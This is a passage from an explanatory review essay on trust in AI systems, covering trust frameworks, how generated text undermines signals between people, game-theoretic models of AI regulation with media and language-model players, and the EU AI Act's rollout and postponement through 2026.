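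This last difference is the most convincing. Randomness matters less than the essay implies, since a wrong answer would still be wrong if it were the same every time. Wikipedia and search engines also cover many subjects and have biases, so some of the contrast is a matter of degree, although the essay calls it a difference in kind. But an answer that the reader cannot judge takes a lot of effort to check, and the earlier models show why that effort matters.

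The essay analyses the decision to trust using a framework from *What is it like to trust a rock?* (Lewis and Marsh, 2022), which covers trust in objects as well as people. A person judges four things about the other party: its competence, its predictability, its honesty and integrity, and its willingness to act in the person's interest. The decision also depends on the person's attitude to risk and on the situation. The essay considers language models doubtful on all four criteria. It doubts their willingness to act in the user's interest, for example, because the company behind a model needs a return on its investment and may want data, subscriptions or political influence.

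Lewis and Marsh also describe proxy trust, in which people trust a technology because they trust the organisation behind it, or trust the organisation because they trust its technology. Andras and colleagues had described the first kind in 2018, using the example of a car buyer who trusts the manufacturer and not each worker who made a part. Powers and colleagues worry that trust can move to an organisation that has not earned it. They argue that people are used to trusting non-profit sources of knowledge and may extend that trust to companies that sell language models. They compare this to cryptocurrencies, which require people to move their trust from banks to the owners and programmers of a blockchain.

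The essay's most original claim is that language models also make it harder for people to trust each other. The first part of the argument concerns costly signalling, the idea from biology that a signal is believable when it takes resources to produce. A careful reference letter used to show that someone had thought the candidate worth the time. If anyone can generate one in 30 seconds, it shows very little. The second part concerns indirect reciprocity, in which people decide how to treat someone from what others report about them. Online reviews work this way, and convincing fakes are now easy to write. In the terms of the earlier models, easily generated text increases the effort needed to check other people.

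Powers and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Referees could attach evidence for their claims or talk to the employer by phone.
- Universities could use more closed-book and oral exams.
- Review sites could give more weight to reviews with proof, such as evidence that the reviewer stayed at the hotel on those dates.

These would help, but a phone call takes up the employer's time as well as the referee's. Proof of a stay rules out reviewers who never came, but a real guest can still threaten a hotel with a bad review. The letter may also be a weaker example than it looks, because writing a warm reference takes about as long for a poor candidate as for a good one. Much of the letter's value therefore probably came from the referee's reputation, which a language model does not remove.

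The essay offers an argument with examples but no new data. It does not measure how much trust between people has fallen or show whether language models caused the fall. Its evidence that teachers now distrust dissertations containing certain words is anecdotal, as the essay states.

The essay's warning about answers that sound authoritative but are "absolute garbage" has also aged. The best models of 2026 are much more reliable than those available when it was written, and their typical output no longer fits that description. Better models do not weaken the argument about signals, because better text makes it harder to tell who put in the effort. Checks are also still needed. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches any error. If one answer in ten is wrong, checking is worthwhile when an error would take more than 50 minutes to fix, and if one in a hundred is wrong, when it would take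 more than eight hours. People who use better models may sensibly check less, but they will then miss more of the errors that remain.

### Does checking less mean trusting?

The definition of trust as reduced monitoring leaves out part of what people usually mean by the word. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) quotes an influential 1995 definition by Mayer and others, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". By this definition, a programmer can trust a colleague and still review the colleague's code because company rules require it.

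Many philosophers would add that trust is more than reliance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, many who work on the subject would deny that people trust a chair, even though they rely on it not to collapse. In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Al argues that the word should not apply to relations between people and AI, while acknowledging that some people do feel such trust and that people trust animals and institutions. Reduced monitoring comes closest to the inductive and social trust of the 2018 article. It reveals little about moral trust, which that article describes as fundamental to relationships between people.

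A more practical problem is that people also check less when they have given up on a system. *Trust or Check?* includes users who, after three bad experiences in a row, stop using a system and look at it only occasionally. They monitor as rarely as trusters do, but for the opposite reason. Someone who has never checked may be trusting, indifferent or too busy. An experimenter therefore has to record what people saw before they stopped checking and whether they kept using the system.

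Perret and colleagues propose experiments in which people receive advice from an AI system and can pay to verify it. They cite a version of the Trust Game by Goeschl and Jarke (2017) in which participants checked less often when checks cost money, and less often in later rounds. The decline over time looks like growing trust, but people may check less when it costs money because they find it too expensive, without trusting their partner any more than before. To compare trust in two AI systems, an experimenter would need to charge the same price for checking each and make errors equally harmful. Even then, the experiment would measure only how much people trust the systems, and a separate test of accuracy would be needed to determine whether they should.

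## Why regulation alone may not make trust in AI justified

Few people can test an AI system themselves, so most have to rely on someone else to do it, and a regulator is the obvious choice. In *The stuff we swim in* (2023), Powers, Linnyk and ten co-authors, including Han, Pitt, Ekárt, Lewis and Marsh, argue that regulators alone cannot make trust in AI justified. They reject both the view that regulation and explainable AI will solve the problem and the view that nobody can control AI.

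### The triangle and what it leaves out

Powers and colleagues start from what they call the traditional model, a triangle of regulators, developers and AI systems. Regulators make rules for developers and certify their systems. Users trust a system by proxy, because they trust the regulator and the developer. Powers and colleagues find this model in EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires explanations for automated decisions. The AI Act, which was still a proposal when they wrote, sorts systems into four levels of risk and bans those at the top level. High-risk systems need a CE mark, the EU's sign of product conformity.

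They accept that regulation works when circumstances change slowly, as with regular vehicle inspections, which they link to fewer road accidents. But AI changes faster than governments can draft and pass laws, and courts may then have to settle what the laws mean. They call this delay "law lag". Their example is the CumEx scandal, in which traders claimed tax refunds they were not owed and regulators found the loopholes only once people were exploiting them. Late rules may also go too far and block useful systems. Both problems favour large technology companies, which have the resources to stay ahead.

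The triangle also assumes that regulators and developers want what is good for users, but regulators have to balance conflicting interests and developers need income. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train, and a company with costs like that may put revenue before ethics. It may also resort to "bluewashing", making superficial or misleading claims about the ethics of its products.

How much this proves depends on how one reads the thesis. Few people would dispute that regulation is not enough by itself. But Powers and colleagues also make the stronger claim that regulation will have its intended effects only if other influences on people regain strength. To support this claim, they need an account of those influences.

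### Five fields and some borrowed physics

The second diagram is a square with the user in the middle. At its corners are governments and regulators, powerful organisations, universities, and the media and other commentators, all of which have some influence on the user. Behind them are five "fields", or background conditions that shape what people do: culture, knowledge, nature, structural power and technology. For example, respecting the word of elders is a cultural norm that affects whose advice people follow. The article gives no example for nature.

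The physics enters with the third diagram, the pentagon. Gravity acts on every particle in a system, and if such a field changes much more slowly than the particles collide, physicists can treat it as constant. Models of cooperation do much the same when they give everybody one fixed social norm. Powers and colleagues think that AI now changes technology too quickly for this. They write the technology field as

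φ = φ̄ + η,

where φ̄ is its steady average and η its fluctuation, and they treat the fluctuation as an additional agent. The AI system therefore becomes the fifth actor in the diagram, while technology also remains a field, which grows over time and squeezes the other four.

They propose describing all this with the Boltzmann–Vlasov equations, which combine collisions between particles with the effects of a changing field. But they do not write these equations out for a society, solve them or fit them to data, and they do not explain how anyone would measure a field such as culture. In the pentagon, they therefore assume that technology grows at the expense of the other fields rather than deriving it. Their evidence is a few examples, such as a year in which language models dominated debates on education policy.

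The article also uses the formalism to explain why people see chatbots as agents. This seems wrong, because an effective agent in physics is a way of keeping track of a fluctuation, and it would appear in the equations whether or not the technology could hold a conversation. A simpler explanation is that chatbots answer in fluent sentences.

None of this weakens the institutional argument, which doesn't depend on the equations or on the comparison of society to a gas. Law can still lag behind technology, and regulators can still have aims of their own.

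### What the article recommends

Powers and colleagues mainly recommend educating adults as well as children about AI, with more emphasis on its uses and ethics than on algorithms. They compare this to road safety, which everyone had to learn once cars were common, including people who never drove. Citizens who understand what influences them could form coalitions and change those influences. They also warn that such education may mostly reach people who are already wealthy and well educated.

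It also calls for more civic participation, for example through citizens' assemblies and data cooperatives, which AI could support. Universities should regain a larger role in basic AI research, where industry's role has grown, and independent media should help the public judge AI.

These proposals are sensible but untested, and the article's own objections apply to some of them. School curricula change slowly, so education may lag behind AI as much as law does. Universities and media companies also have vested interests. The article states that these should not guide them, but gives little detail on how to prevent this.

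### A game with three players

In their 2024 preprint on regulation, Alalawi and colleagues modelled the relationship between users, developers and regulators as a game. A user adopts an AI system or doesn't, a developer complies with safety rules or cuts corners, and a regulator enforces the rules or saves the expense. Each group is a separate population whose members copy one another's successful strategies.

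In the main example, a safe system is worth 4 to a user who adopts it. Each adoption also brings the developer 4 in sales and the regulator 4 in funding. Complying costs the developer 0.5 and enforcement costs the regulator 0.5. If an enforcing regulator catches an unsafe developer, the developer loses 1.5 and the regulator pays another 0.5 to punish it. An unsafe system is worth 4ε to the user, where ε is below zero if the system does more harm than good. When the user adopts, the payoffs are:

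| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Complies | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Cuts corners | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Cuts corners | Does not enforce | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

If regulators enforce the rules, developers comply, because complying earns them 3.5 and cutting corners earns them 2.5. But regulators earn more by not enforcing, whatever developers do. Without enforcement, developers cut corners, and a larger fine doesn't deter them because nobody collects it. Users then adopt unsafe systems if they still benefit from them, and otherwise stay away.

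One remedy is for the government to reward regulators who catch unsafe developers. With a reward of 2, a regulator who faces an unsafe developer earns 5 by enforcing and 4 by looking away. But once developers comply there is nobody to catch, so regulators stop enforcing and developers go back to cutting corners. If users adopt throughout, the equations for a very large population give these averages over a cycle:

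share of developers cutting corners = cost of enforcement / (reward − cost of punishing) = 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3

share of regulators enforcing = cost of complying / fine = 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3.

Doubling the fine would halve the share of regulators who enforce but leave the share of unsafe developers at a third. To halve the share of unsafe developers, the government would have to raise the reward from 2 to 3.5. A higher reward helps only when ε is above zero. In simulations with 100 members in each population, users never adopted a harmful technology, whatever the reward.

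The other remedy is conditional trust, where users learn how regulators have behaved and adopt AI only if the regulator enforces the rules. If developers comply, a regulator who enforces still earns 3.5, but one who doesn't now earns 0 instead of 4 because the users leave. Regulators then do better by enforcing, and developers do better by complying. In the simulations, this led to widespread adoption of safe systems, whether or not unsafe ones were harmful.

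A regulator stops enforcing when enforcement costs too much. If it costs 5 instead of 0.5, a regulator with conditional users earns −1 by enforcing and 0 by not enforcing. The break-even cost is 4, the regulator's income from an adoption. Conditional trust can then even leave users worse off. With ε at 0.2, an unsafe system is still worth 0.8 to them, but they give that up because they adopt only when the regulator enforces. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build their own capacity to test AI and subsidise organisations that test it well. They also want a register of AI models, so that users can tell which evaluation belongs to which system.

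The result for conditional trust depends heavily on how regulators are funded. In the model, they are paid only when users adopt AI, as if from a tax on sales. An agency with a fixed budget of 4 would earn 3.5 by enforcing and 4 by not enforcing, whether users stayed or left, so their opinion of it would give it no reason to enforce. Voters or ministers might pressure it to do so, but the model doesn't include them.

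Compliance may also be hard to start. Developers gain from complying only when the share of conditional users multiplied by the share of enforcing regulators is above one third. If nobody uses the technology, no regulator earns anything by enforcing. Random changes of strategy get the simulated populations out of this state, but a real market might need outside help. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves out races between companies and competition between jurisdictions. Their final version, published online in July 2025, keeps the same main conclusions.

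### Who tells the users?

In the 2024 game, users know how regulators behave, but the game doesn't explain how they found out. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) added the media as a fourth player. Its eighteen authors, including Powers and Han, also wrote a companion paper on language models. Both papers came out of a workshop on modelling AI governance.

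A commentator can pay to investigate and then give a correct recommendation, or can guess and be wrong half the time. A correct recommendation improves the commentator's reputation, and a wrong one costs 1. If all users follow the advice, investigating pays when

0.5 × (reputational gain + 1) > cost of investigating.

Any gain in reputation is enough at a cost of 0.5, but at a cost of 5 the gain has to exceed 9, more than twice what a safe system is worth to its user.

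The outcome depends on whom the commentators investigate. If they report accurately on developers, an unsafe developer loses its customers and earns 0 instead of 3.5. Developers then make safe systems even though regulators do nothing. Balabanova and colleagues call this "soft" regulation. If commentators report on regulators instead, they supply the information users need for conditional trust, and the results resemble those of the earlier game. If bad advice hardly harms commentators' reputations and good advice hardly improves them, accurate reporting collapses and more developers make unsafe systems.

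Balabanova and colleagues conclude that developers and regulators should be more transparent, so that investigating them takes fewer resources. This adds a mechanism to the 2023 article's call for stronger media, but the mechanism works only if the media's audience rewards accuracy. Investigations in the model also always find the truth, whereas a journalist who looks into an AI company may not.

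### Language models as players

Both 2025 papers also had language models play the games. Every player in a game ran on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large. The players saw the payoffs, could not communicate and had to answer only "Option A" or "Option B".

In the media game, which lasted one round, commentators investigated when the reputational gain was high enough, and regulators mostly did not enforce. Developers usually complied when commentators investigated them and less often when commentators investigated regulators. These results broadly fit the theory, but the prompt may have confused the players, because for three of the four roles it describes the two choices in one order and labels them in the reverse order.

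In the companion paper, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Mistral models play the three-player game for either one round or ten. The cost of enforcement was 0.5 or 5, and ε was 0.2 or −0.1. In the one-round game, conditional trust made the GPT-4o players more willing to adopt, comply and enforce. It made the Mistral players less willing, and they mostly did none of the three. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation among the Mistral players fell at first and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues also gave some players personalities, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator. In most of these games, users did not adopt, developers did not comply and regulators did not enforce.

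Buscemi and colleagues warn in their abstract that conditional trust may damage the "social pact" between users, developers and regulators. That is too much to conclude from two models with conflicting results. Some of the results also suggest that the Mistral players were not following the payoffs. When users trusted unconditionally and enforcement cost 5, Mistral regulators still tended to enforce, even though this gave them a payoff of −1 instead of 4. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that training data influenced the players' decisions and note that the results depend greatly on which model is used. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how people or real regulators would behave, and newer models might well play differently.

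### What EU law can do

The AI Act is now law. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the EU published the final law in July 2024. The first bans took effect in February 2025, rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots followed in August 2025, and most other provisions have applied since 2 August 2026. A ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, was due to take effect on 2 December 2026.

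But the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the date the rules start to apply from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit checks, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In late 2026, the requirements that most resemble the triangle do not yet apply, so nobody can tell from experience whether they make trust justified.

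Joanna Bryson, who hosted Powers' postdoctoral research at Bath, is more hopeful about this kind of law. Bryson (2024), in *Human Experience and AI Regulation*, calls the AI Act "almost an afterthought" to other EU digital laws, but credits it with making clear that digital products fall under product law. Product law requires companies to avoid known bad practice and follow the best practice in their industry. When one company finds a safer method and publishes it, the others have to improve too, so the law can keep up without constant amendment. Under the Digital Services Act, another EU law, companies must assess the risks of their own services, and officials check the work. Bryson also notes that Google and Microsoft threatened to withdraw from the EU over the GDPR, but stayed and more or less complied.

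This is a disagreement with the 2023 article about whether law lags behind technology and how far governments can control large technology companies. The record since then is mixed. The EU added general-purpose models to the Act while it was still under negotiation, which shows that legislators can react to new technology. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies could use to show that high-risk systems comply, and by October 2026 they had published only one. This suggests that good practice can lag too, at least when committees have to write it down. The missing standards were among the official reasons for the postponement.

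Bryson's view is consistent with the claim that regulation alone may not justify trust in AI. She defends EU law on the condition that authorities enforce it well, and thinks enforcement requires limits on the power of large companies. The 2023 article reflects the same concern by listing structural power among its fields.

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, the legal scholars Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) object to how the EU defines trustworthy AI. They examined the proposed Act and its consequences for AI in public services. They found that it treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable, and leaves much of that judgement to developers, many of whom could choose to assess their own high-risk systems. Citizens may judge the same risks differently and often cannot opt out of a public service. Laux and colleagues argue that nobody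 can settle whether a system is trustworthy before it goes on sale, because trustworthiness depends on continuing controls, communication and accountability.

Their objection supports the 2023 article's criticism of certificates, but it does not show that regulation must fall short. A law could require continuing controls, and the Act has a chapter on monitoring AI systems after they reach the market. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* takes a more favourable view of certification, in which users rely on the CE mark as a shortcut and regulators oversee its accuracy. Whether the mark deserves trust depends on how well regulators do this, which is the problem Alalawi and colleagues modelled.

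Others think the Act already demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises it for overregulating high-risk systems and argues that the 2026 amendment postponed this problem without fixing it. Powers and colleagues had warned that rules introduced late might be too strict. But if the Act's requirements are excessive, the remedy is to change them, since better public education about AI would not make them less demanding.
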